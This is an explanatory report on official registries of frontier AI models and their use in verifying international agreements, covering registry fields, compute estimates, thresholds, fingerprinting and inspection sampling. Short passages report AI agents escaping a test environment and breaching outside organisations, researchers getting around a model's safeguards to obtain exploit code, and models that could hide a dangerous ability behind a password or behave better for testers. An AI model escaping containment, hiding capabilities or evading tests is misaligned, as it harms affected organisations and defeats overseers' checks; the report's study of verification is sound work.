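# Model registries as a means of verifying international agreements on AI

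## What a model registry is and what it could help verify

A model registry is an official database of advanced AI models and the companies that build them. A law or an agreement obliges developers to supply the entries. Each entry names the developer and gives the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, what it can do, and which tests the developer ran on it. Governments keep registries of medical devices, pesticides, cars and nuclear sources, and since 2023 several researchers have argued for a registry of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Most of these proposals concern one government and the firms that sell in its market. International use is harder, because one government would rely on entries from another country to judge whether that country is keeping an agreement on AI.

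In AI governance, a "model registry" is an official database of AI models. The research group Convergence Analysis (2024) notes that inside a firm, the phrase usually means a private database of trained models, which engineers use for version control and to compare training runs. A firm's database may hold many saved versions of what the official registry treats as a single model, so any law or treaty has to say which of them counts.

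### Where the idea comes from

China has required companies to file certain algorithms with the state under rules it announced in 2021. On 12 July 2023, a legal scholar, a former judge who then headed the Carnegie Endowment, and a technology publisher proposed a national registry specifically for large models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) asked governments to register generative models whose capabilities exceed a threshold set slightly above GPT-4's, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government, but would keep the model itself and the data files. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

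The scheme was meant to let a government find out who was building what. It set no safety standard and required no particular test. Hadfield (2026) later explained in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the threshold marked the point beyond which governments could no longer see what developers were doing, and was not an estimate of where danger begins.

A fuller design followed a year later. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, with Hadfield among the authors, listed the fields they wanted:

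- the developer's identity, and whether the model is open-source;
- the number of parameters and a high-level description of the architecture;
- the computing power used in training, retraining and post-training (the later rounds that shape a finished model's behaviour);
- the amount, type and origin of the training data;
- general information about the hardware;
- the security standards that protect the model's key components;
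- the method and results of any evaluations;
- the model's functions, and how the developer monitors it after release.

Developers would register a model before deployment and then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. To save work, they could group models into families and maintain full information only for the most capable members. Each country would run its own registry, compatible with international standards. McKernon and colleagues expected the registry to help governments share information across borders quickly after an extreme incident. Verifying that another state has complied with an agreement would require more from the same entries, and how much more depends on what a model physically is.

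### Models, weights and training compute

A model in this sense is a large neural network. It takes an input, such as a question converted into a sequence of numbers, performs an enormous number of multiplications and additions on it, and produces an output, such as a paragraph of text. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine the result of those operations. They are set during training by a learning program, not written by engineers. The program works through a mass of data and adjusts the weights by trial and error until the outputs improve. Hadfield notes that nobody can currently read the finished software and explain why it behaves as it does. So an inspector with the complete file of weights would still need tests, or the developer's own account, to learn what the model can do.

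Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without repeating the training. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. This makes weights much harder to count than the objects in silos and hangars that arms inspectors are used to counting.

Training leaves a much larger trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, defines large-scale AI development as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The paper bases its approach to verification on the use of these chips because stored data and algorithms take up too little space to track, and electricity has too many other uses.

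The standard measure of that work is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, and is a different quantity.) For a dense model, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

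training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of six comes from counting the operations for each weight and token. Processing the token takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 9,500 years to do this, and 30,000 such chips would need just under four months. An inspector can therefore look for the hardware and the period of use that a compute figure in a registry implies.

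The formula also provides a first check on whether the figures in an entry are consistent. If a developer declares the parameters and tokens of the example but only 10²⁵ FLOP, one of the three figures must be wrong by a factor of about twelve. This check catches careless errors, but a developer who understates the tokens and the compute in proportion will pass it.

A rule that uses this estimate needs to specify which operations count, or two developers could report very different totals for similar work. Many models are sparse, meaning that only part of the network works on any one token, and for those the formula should count only the active weights. The estimate also covers only a single pass of training, leaving out later rounds, abandoned runs and computing used to generate training data.

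### Declarations and verification

A registry entry is one kind of declaration, which is a statement by a developer or a state about its own models, chips or activities. Verification means checking such statements, and the conduct behind them, without relying on trust in whoever made them. Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security for the parties involved. A Prover tries to show that it has complied, perhaps falsely, and a Verifier tries to find out whether it has.

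The declarations in their framework would cover much more than the 2023 proposal. Organisations would declare which large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. The declaration of use would include the weights, the training and usage data, and the training code. Special hardware and secured facilities would let a Verifier test this material without being able to take it away. In the registry that Hadfield and colleagues described, developers keep their models and give the government a description. A description is easier to supply and much less dangerous if it leaks, but it gives the Verifier less to test.

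The Prover's identity matters even more. In a national registry, the Prover is a company and the Verifier is its own government, which can punish false filings. McKernon and colleagues suggest fines set as a percentage of turnover. Under an international agreement, the Prover is a government, which may run the registry that the other side is supposed to trust and may have ordered the violation itself. Fines that discourage a company from deceiving its own government do nothing to stop the two from deceiving a third party together.

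### What an agreement might oblige states to do

No binding international agreement that requires states to declare or limit frontier models appears to be in force as of late November 2026. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, and by September only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Antena 3's *Cel mai mare acord din istorie privind Inteligența Artificială a fost semnat* (2026) reports that the declaration 88 countries backed in Delhi describes itself as voluntary. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about testing practices and to set up an alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"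 for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, but "minimum guardrails" sets no limit that an inspector could measure.

The obligations below are therefore candidates for an agreement. Baker and colleagues include tests, halts and the disclosure of training compute in their list of hypothetical rules. The rescinded US order had already asked companies to report planned training runs and how they protected their model weights, though only to the US government.

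| Obligation | Fact a verifier would need | What a registry entry could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Whether any run above the agreed size began without prior notice | A dated entry, if the rules require one before training starts |
| A ceiling on training compute | How many operations went into each model, later rounds of training included | Declared compute, parameters and tokens |
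| Tests before deployment | Whether the model in use is the one that testers examined, and whether it passed before release | Test results, and a means of identifying the model |
| Minimum security for weights | Whether every site that holds a copy of the weights has the agreed protections in working order | The developer's description of its security |
| A pause | Whether any large cluster carried out forbidden training during the agreed period | Only the absence of new entries |

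How much a registry can contribute to the first of these depends on when developers must register. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register models before deployment, which suits an obligation to test. However, a large training run may finish months before anyone outside the company can use the result, and some models are never released to the public. To support notice of training, developers would have to register a run when they plan it and update the entry as the run proceeds.

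Securing model weights is hard to verify for a different reason. The obligation concerns an organisation's daily conduct more than any property of the model. Baker and colleagues leave the general cybersecurity of AI companies outside their main analysis. They suggest that whistleblowers could help where a practice plainly affects most employees' working day, since many people would notice its absence. A verifier could use a written description in a registry to learn what protections to look for, but someone would still have to check on site that they were in place.

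A model registry is least useful for verifying a pause, because the verifier has to establish that something did not happen. A state that trained in secret would file the same records as one that had actually stopped. A registry is most useful for a ceiling on compute, where states declare the same number that the agreement limits, so the relevant claim is at least on record.

An obligation may fail to achieve its purpose even when compliance with it is fully verified. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a model stayed under a given number of operations, or below a given score on a risk test, does not show that the model is safe. Its safety depends on whether the negotiators chose the right rule.

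### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear activities under agreements with states, has to check that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it should have. The same two questions apply to declarations about AI. The IAEA (2013) linked correctness and completeness to two assurances: that a state is not diverting nuclear material from its declared activities, and that it has no undeclared ones. The agency's authority to check for undeclared activities has occasionally faced legal challenges, although law and practice since the early 1990s support it.

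Suppose a state has five models above an agreed threshold but files entries, all accurate, for only four. An inspector could spend a year on those entries, comparing the declared compute with data centre records and each declared model with the one in service, and find nothing wrong. These checks would not reveal the fifth model, because no entry leads to it.

For this reason, a registry directly helps verify only correctness, by giving the verifier a specific claim to test in each entry. Verifying completeness requires other evidence, either about where chips are and what they were doing or from people who know about the undeclared work. A registry can still make undeclared work easier to detect, because a verifier can add up the computing that the declared models required and compare the total with what the state's known chips could have done. And if buyers must check registration, as Hadfield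 and colleagues propose, an unregistered model becomes hard to sell openly, though this does not affect a model that a government or a company keeps for its own use.

A correct declaration may also reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues distinguish a Prover who lies about a model from one who describes it honestly and hopes nobody will notice a missing approval or forbidden training data. A verifier therefore has to check first that the entry is true and then that what it describes is allowed.

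According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, inspectors who received a state's initial report began by verifying its correctness, and they cannot effectively address its completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state. An AI registry would also start with correctness, which is easier to verify, but the success of that check would be a poor measure of the whole arrangement. A state that means to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of detection, as Baker and colleagues reason, is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false entry nineteen times in twenty but a missing one only once in five, the state would leave the model out and face a one-in-five chance of being caught.

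## The case for a confidential registry of disclosures

A state can declare its AI models accurately to others only if it knows what its own companies have built. According to Hadfield, governments still know little about the most advanced models beyond what developers choose to tell them. Advocates of a disclosure registry want to close this gap, mostly for domestic reasons. They argue that a government cannot regulate models it does not know about, so it should first require developers to disclose basic facts in confidence, and leave licences and compulsory tests for later. McKernon and colleagues add an international benefit by analogy with national registries of nuclear material, which support efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

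### Why disclosure would come first

Hadfield uses the scholar James Scott's term "legibility" for a state's ability to see who and what it governs. Early states mapped plots of land and imposed surnames because they needed to know whom to tax. Modern registries serve a similar purpose, and later rules build on them. In Hadfield's account, until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, regulators could see AI well enough through the products that contained it. A bank's credit model or a tumour-detection program had a narrow purpose and an identifiable business responsible for it.

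One general-purpose language model may underlie thousands of products, so a regulator who checks each product never examines the component they share. Scientists cannot predict from a model's design what it will be able to do, and the people who know most about it work under confidentiality agreements. Regulators of earlier secretive industries could still crash-test a car or read a patent, but academic researchers cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model to study it, and tests through a public interface give only partial information.

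Leading scientists also disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, considers the idea ridiculous. A government that made safety tests compulsory now would have to decide which dangers to test for and which results were good enough. If it asked only for disclosure, it could put off those decisions until it had better evidence.

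McKernon and colleagues reject licensing at this stage for a similar reason. Licences and mandatory standards work in mature industries, where regulators know which precautions reduce the risk. Drug regulators know how to run a clinical trial, but no test yet shows that a frontier model is safe. Requiring today's tests by law could delay new models and still give the public false confidence in them. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, defends a broader version of this approach called "radical optionality", which favours policies that widen a government's future choices without significantly hindering technical progress.

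Developers may doubt that a registry would stay so modest. McKernon and colleagues deny that it is a way to bring in excessive regulation later, but their own list of measures it could support includes licences, audits, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches. Hadfield hopes that the registry's staff will become the core of any future regulator. Companies that oppose those measures therefore have a reason to oppose the registry. Advocates can reply that each measure would need separate legislation, and that legislators are less likely to write clumsy laws if they have evidence. This is a fair answer about the quality of future rules, but it doesn't address how many there would be.

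### What each field would tell a government

McKernon and colleagues ask for information that developers mostly have already, and exclude anything that does not serve a stated purpose of the registry.

| Field | What the developer supplies | What it tells a government |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, business or tax number, legal structure, address, emergency contact | Who is answerable for the model, and whom to call in a crisis |
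| Version | Family name, unique version name, market status, date of deployment | Which model a rule or an incident report refers to |
| Openness | Licence terms, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code | Whether the developer could still withdraw the model |
| Parameters | Total number, and the average number active in use | A rough guide to capability |
| Compute | Operations in training, retraining and fine-tuning | Whether the model crosses a legal threshold, and how fast the frontier is moving |
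| Data | Number of tokens, and types of data chosen from a list | Whether the training included sensitive material, such as genetic sequences |
| Architecture | General design, number and types of layers, kinds of input and output, major innovations | How to interpret the size and compute, and how the model differs from similar ones |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters, and the name of any cloud provider | The scale at which the developer can work, and which other firms are involved |
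| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data and source code | How exposed the model is to theft |
| Evaluations | Types of test, methods and results, including attempts to defeat the safeguards | Which dangers the developer has looked for, and what it found |
| Uses | A short description in plain language, with any major alternative uses | Where in the economy the model could help or do harm |
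| Monitoring | Safety indicators, the levels that trigger a response, and the response itself | Whether the developer would notice misuse, and when it would tell the authorities |

Reported figures for total parameters and compute must be accurate to within 10%, and token counts to within 5%. This is precise enough for a government that wants to know roughly where the frontier lies, but it could cause trouble if the same entry were later used to verify a limit on compute. A developer that used 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could report 0.95 × 10²⁶, which is within the margin and below a 10²⁶ limit.

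McKernon and colleagues also would not require developers to disclose the location of their data centres, the sources of their training data or a design detailed enough to copy, because a leak could help saboteurs, competitors or people suing the company. An international verifier would want at least the data centre locations.

The evaluations field is the most relevant to danger but the hardest to compare. Each developer reports the tests it chose to run, so two companies could report equally reassuring results from tests of very different difficulty. Even so, if one developer finds that its model helps with cyberattacks, an official who can read every entry, rather than only one, can see which competitors have never tested for this.

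### Which models would have to register

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues offered a set of example thresholds. A model would need an entry if it met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data;
- at least 10¹² parameters active while it runs;
- at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field or the model had been shown to make work in such a field easier for newcomers.

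The high-risk fields were nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons, biology, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself without human help.

The authors chose thresholds that excluded every model released before January 2024 but would catch the next generation. The largest training set they knew of, 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was about a sixth of the token threshold. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training that model's 405 billion parameters took 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two-fifths of the compute threshold.

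A dense model would usually cross the compute threshold first. A model with 10¹² parameters reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens, roughly as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. The parameter threshold therefore matters only for very large models trained on fewer tokens than that. The token threshold matters only for models with fewer than about 170 billion parameters, because a larger model would cross the compute threshold before reaching 10¹⁴ tokens.

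Developers can keep all three figures private, so outsiders can only estimate how many of today's models exceed these thresholds. A registry would provide the actual number. The compute threshold also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight or nine months. If this rate continued, then after two years a developer could match the capability of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model would not need an entry, even though it would be as capable as the models the threshold was meant to catch.

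The lower threshold for high-risk fields could bring many more models into the registry, depending on how regulators read it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, and in one case the model produced code that showed how to exploit a software flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic regards this as routine defensive work. A regulator who disagreed could conclude that a large share of the models on the market make cyberattacks easier for newcomers, and that those that used at least 10²³ FLOP need an entry.

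### Model families and updates

Developers release many variants of a model, and a full entry for each would create too much paperwork. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the name later covered at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping variants into model families, an idea they took from the US drug regulator, which lets a manufacturer register medicines together if they differ only in dose strength.

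A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by 20% in size, total compute or training data. It would also need one if it improved by 20% on a test of a dangerous capability or scored above a set level, although reliable tests of this kind do not yet exist. For any other new version, the developer would report only the name. Two years after the first registration, new releases would have to start a new family, because better methods can make a later model far more capable at the same size.

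All models in a family would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one. This discourages a developer from putting all its models into a single family, because the small ones would then be subject to the same requirements as the largest.

The 20% rule needs a fixed baseline. If regulators compared each version with the one before it, a developer could release four versions, each 19% larger than the last, and double the size of its model without filing a second full entry (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0). If they compared each version with the last one that had a full entry, the second release would be 42% larger and would need a new full entry.

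Even with a fixed baseline, the rule could miss a change in safeguards that matters more than size. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The two are identical in size, compute and data, so whichever was registered second would need only a name in the registry unless a capability test showed a difference. A government worried about cyberattacks would want to know that Mythos has fewer safeguards, which the name alone would not show.

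McKernon and colleagues chose twice-yearly updates as a compromise between quarterly and yearly ones. They thought quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, would put constant pressure on companies, and that a yearly update would be out of date well before the next one. Safeguards can change faster than any of these schedules. Anthropic trained and deployed a new filter for Fable 5 within three weeks of the Amazon finding, and a half-yearly entry could have described the old safeguards for months afterwards. Requiring companies to report major changes to safeguards as they happen would solve this problem with little added burden.

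### Enforcement through buyers

McKernon and colleagues would fine developers who fail to register, but they expect customers to do most of the enforcement. The registry's staff would give each registered model a unique identifier and a digital certificate, like those that let a web browser confirm a site's identity. Anyone could search a public portal to learn whether a model was registered, but the rest of the entry would stay confidential. Before using a model above the thresholds, a business would have to check whether it was registered or face a fine. This requirement could begin six to twelve months after the registry opened, to give buyers time to learn about it.

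Other laws work this way. Employers must check that a new employee has the right to work, banks must identify their customers, and US pharmacies must confirm that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. In each case the state enlists those who already deal with the person or firm it wants to regulate, so it needs fewer inspectors.

The scope of the duty has narrowed over time. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues applied it to individuals, companies and governments. McKernon and colleagues thought prosecuting everyone who uses a chatbot would be a poor use of public money, and focused on firms that build models into phones, search engines and software. Hadfield's 2026 article refers to commercial purchasers.

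Foreign developers would also be under pressure to register, since their customers could not lawfully use an unregistered model. This part of the design could help an international agreement most, because members could close their markets to models from developers in countries that had not joined, even without any power to inspect those developers. The pressure depends on how much a developer needs those customers.

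Buyers would also struggle to interpret a missing entry. A model missing from the portal may be illegal or too small to need registration, and the buyer cannot see the compute figure that would show which. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to demand a written guarantee that a model is either registered or exempt. Someone would then be liable if the guarantee were false, but the buyer would still have to take the developer's word.

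### Suspension as an off-switch

Because buyers must check that a model's registration is valid, a government could halt use of the model by suspending its registration. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's status each time a customer sends the model a request. If a developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its competitors had not yet tested for, officials could suspend registrations within hours, and customers would have to stop using those models.

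Suspension would work best for models that run on the developer's own servers. McKernon and colleagues point out that once a developer has published the weights, nobody can cut off access at a single point, because other people already have copies. Suspension would still oblige law-abiding companies to stop using their copies if the law covered internal use, a question Hadfield leaves open.

The United States halted two models in June 2026 without any such registry. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after officials learned of the Amazon finding, the government ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals worldwide, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably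 check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

The controls lasted 18 days. Officials relaxed them for Mythos first. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access before the general restrictions ended. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

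A government can therefore stop a model quickly without a registry if the developer is within its reach and runs the model itself. A registry could add rules about when and how to stop one. The US order distinguished users by nationality, which the company could not check. A suspension under a registry would instead apply to a model and to everyone who bought it in that country's market. Users elsewhere would keep their access unless their own governments also acted. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

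A registry could also have improved the evidence for the decision. Anthropic objected that other models already on the market could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but it did run comparisons. If officials had held evaluation results from every developer, and the developers had run comparable tests, they could have made a similar comparison before issuing the order. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

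The episode ended in something like conditional registration. Sobhan reports that the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The letter setting these conditions bound only Anthropic, but a registry law could apply similar ones to every developer.

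An off-switch may still make the disclosures less honest. A developer that tests thoroughly and reports a dangerous capability gives officials grounds to suspend its model, while a competitor that never ran the test has nothing to report. Penalties for fraud or omission do not help, because the competitor has hidden nothing. Governments could reduce the problem by asking every developer to test for a danger once one of them had found it, and suspending only the models of developers that refused or failed the test. But this would make the test compulsory, and the advocates of disclosure wanted to postpone compulsory tests.

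### Whether registration before public release is early enough

McKernon and colleagues considered requiring an entry earlier than public release but rejected the idea for now. An early entry would be less reliable, because a developer cannot say how much compute the later rounds of training will take or what the finished model will be able to do. Companies also build many models that they never release, and registering each one would burden both the companies and the registry's staff. Release also greatly increases the number of people who might misuse a model or find a weakness in it.

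They accepted that a model could do harm before release, if it escaped control during a test or if someone stole the weights. They observed that in other industries registration comes before a product can harm the public, and they hoped that governments would eventually gain similar visibility into AI development. Manufacturers register a pesticide before they produce it, and regulators review a nuclear plant from the design stage.

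Events in the summer of 2026 made the need for a confidential registry more urgent. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that studies AI capabilities, found that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Anadolu Agency reported in the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that one of these models was internal to the company. A registry that required entries only before public release would have had no record of that model.

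Officials could have learned from an earlier entry which companies had capable agents under test, what security those companies claimed to have, and whom to call. The entry would not have prevented these breaches, because registration sets no safety standard. The information would also have been incomplete, because the UK institute is a government body that tests other organisations' models, and a registry of developers would not show what happens on a tester's computers.

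Restricted releases could also escape registration. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. If access for a hundred vetted organisations does not count as public access, a developer could put its most powerful model into commercial use and never register it. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to register a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

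McKernon and colleagues hold that a product should be registered before it can harm the public, and by that criterion the 2026 incidents favour an earlier date. Their objection about reliability still counts against requiring a full entry at that stage, but much less against requiring a short notice. Before a large training run begins, a developer can already give its name and emergency contact, the compute it plans to use and how it will protect the weights. It could file these facts first and complete the entry before release. The burden would be small if the duty applied only to runs expected to cross the thresholds, since most experimental models would fall below them. The law would still have to cover a run that grew beyond its plan, for instance by requiring notice as soon as the compute used passed the threshold.

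## The case for a registry within a wider verification system

A government can punish its own companies for false registry entries, but it has no such power over a rival state. Researchers who study international agreements on AI therefore trust disclosure less than advocates of national registries do. In their view, a state's declaration is only as useful to a rival as the rival's means of checking it. A model registry becomes useful between states when it is part of a system of checks.

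In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine the United States and China each trying to confirm that the other is complying with an agreement. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. The checks they look for require the other state to open its data centres and hand over records, but do not depend on its honesty. A developer could start reporting its own test results within a year, but they judge that such reports would give other states very little confidence.

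### Why rivals need more than declarations

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, describes the problem as a social dilemma. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each will race if it expects the other to cheat. Restraint can last if each side can detect cheating soon enough to respond. Verification also deters cheating and lets an honest state prove its good conduct.

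How much verification states want depends on what they could lose. States concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after working out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that had the same doubt about frontier AI might accept a registry of unchecked declarations. Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand much more verification if they believe that AI could shift the balance of power.

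If states exchange declarations that nobody checks, a state that lies also gains an advantage. It learns how capable the honest state's models are and how much computing they needed, but gives false information in return.

Spying can fill only part of the gap. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. Harack and colleagues add that a government that learns of a violation through an informant may keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose the source.

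Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing the products that a rival sells to the public would not be enough, though it would be simpler. The tester would never see a model that the rival uses privately, for example to run a disinformation campaign. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester's questions or internet address and supply a better-behaved model. And the tester would learn little from a model's behaviour about how the developer trained it, which may be what the agreement regulates.

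### Four ways to cheat and four things to verify

A state that wanted to carry out a large training run of a kind forbidden by an agreement could do so in four ways. It could describe the run as something else, such as a weather simulation. It could declare the run truthfully and hope that nobody notices it is forbidden. It could use chips in a known data centre without reporting the work. Or it could build a data centre that nobody else knows about.

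Baker and colleagues set the verifier one task, which they call a subgoal, for each of these:

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of computing took place as described | Make a false declaration |
| 1.B | Declared uses have the properties the rules require | Declare a violation openly and hope it passes |
| 2.A | Known clusters have no large undeclared uses | Leave work at a known site out of the declaration |
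| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist that could be used for violations | Hide the chips |

A verifier that completes all four tasks can rule out any large violation, because together the tasks cover every possibility. Any large use of AI chips takes place on a cluster that the verifier either knows about or does not. The owner of a known cluster has either declared the use or left it out. A declared use is described either truthfully or falsely, and a truthfully described use either follows the rules or breaks them.

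Verification is harder if a state cheats in small amounts. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a state could carry out 6 × 10²⁵ unreported operations at a known site and another 6 × 10²⁵ at a hidden one. Each amount is below the limit, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each task at half the overall limit, so that both parts of this run would be large enough for the verifier to look for.

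The framework covers only large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues see as an advantage because inspectors can leave small users alone. They also acknowledge a drawback, since a frontier model might be dangerous even when only a few people use it.

Some promises need fewer checks. If a state has promised its partners access to a particular model, it only has to show that this model produces the answers they receive, and the partners do not need to search for hidden data centres. Verifying a promise that something will not happen anywhere in a country requires all four tasks.

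### The registry as a list of claims to check

A state can prove that it has a certain model by demonstrating it, but proving that it has no others is much harder. Harack and colleagues see declarations as the practical answer to this problem. Without declarations, an inspector would have to work out from physical traces what every chip was doing, which is difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. Declarations reduce the inspector's task to finding a discrepancy.

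For example, a company might report in the registry that it trained a model on 20,000 chips at a named site from March to May. If power records show that the site was almost idle in April, either the registry entry or the power records must be wrong. An inspector can then ask about the discrepancy without first having to identify the forbidden work.

Comparing a state's total declared work with the capacity of its known chips also narrows the search for undeclared work, but Harack and colleagues caution that this fails if the state has been making chips in secret.

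Harack and colleagues discuss the model registry in one paragraph of an appendix to their report. They define it as a database that records each model's fingerprint, its maker, the tests run on it and their results, and the total computing used to train it, including the computing used to train any earlier models that went into it. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from the model's files. They expect the registry to help governments recognise a model when they encounter it again and keep track of how developers have tested it.

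Scher and Thiergart describe several other registers. One would record each AI chip's owner and location, and the owner would update it whenever the chip changed hands. Another would list the factories and other important sites in the chip supply chain. Data centre operators would also keep a log of how their chips had been used.

A model's entry is easier to check if it refers to these other records. For example, the entry might list 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 chips over four months. The operator's log should then show those chips in use during those months, and the chip register should list the building they were in. Inspectors could visit the building and count the chips. A state that invented the entry would have to falsify the log and the register to match, and put the right number of chips in the building.

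### Following one obligation step by step

Suppose two states agree on a set of tests that a frontier model must pass before either state deploys it widely. They would first have to define "widely", perhaps as use on more than a certain number of chips. A company in one state then builds a model, and inspectors acting for the other state want to know whether the company has complied.

The company first files an entry that names the model and its version, states how much computing was used to train it, and lists the clusters that will run it. The inspectors do not yet have any evidence that the entry is accurate.

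Next, the company deposits the model's fingerprint. It makes the fingerprint by running the weights, and the software that operates them, through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. Two terabytes of weights might become 32 bytes. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights, so the company can give it to a rival state without giving away the model. Once the registry has recorded the fingerprint and the date, the company cannot substitute another model and claim that it was the one registered.

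Next, inspectors test the model. They have to know that the model they are testing is the one in the registry entry, so the test machine recalculates its fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that would run only code approved by both sides and sign the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. The registry then records that the model with this fingerprint passed these tests on this date.

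A model can pass a test and still have dangerous abilities. Harack and colleagues warn that tests show only the minimum a model can do, since users often discover further abilities months after release. A state might also train a model to hide a dangerous ability until someone enters a password. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled examiners with full access would detect this. If the examiners missed it, the registry would correctly record that the model passed, even though it had the dangerous ability.

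After the model goes into service, the inspectors choose machines at random from the clusters listed in its entry, obtain the fingerprint of the model each one is running, and look it up in the registry. Harack and colleagues think that declaring the fingerprint and the hardware's identifiers is enough to support a simple rule, such as allowing only approved models to run.

Because the inspectors choose machines at random, they do not have to examine every one. If the company ran an untested model on one machine in 20, a check of 50 machines would find it with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If it used only one machine in 200, the probability would fall to about 22%. These figures assume that a machine cannot report a false fingerprint.

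The inspectors can then reach one of three findings:

- If the fingerprint matches an entry with a pass, that machine is running a model that has been through the tests.
- If it matches an entry without a pass, and the model is in wide use, the company has broken the rule.
- If it matches no entry, the company is running either an unregistered model or a changed version of a registered one.

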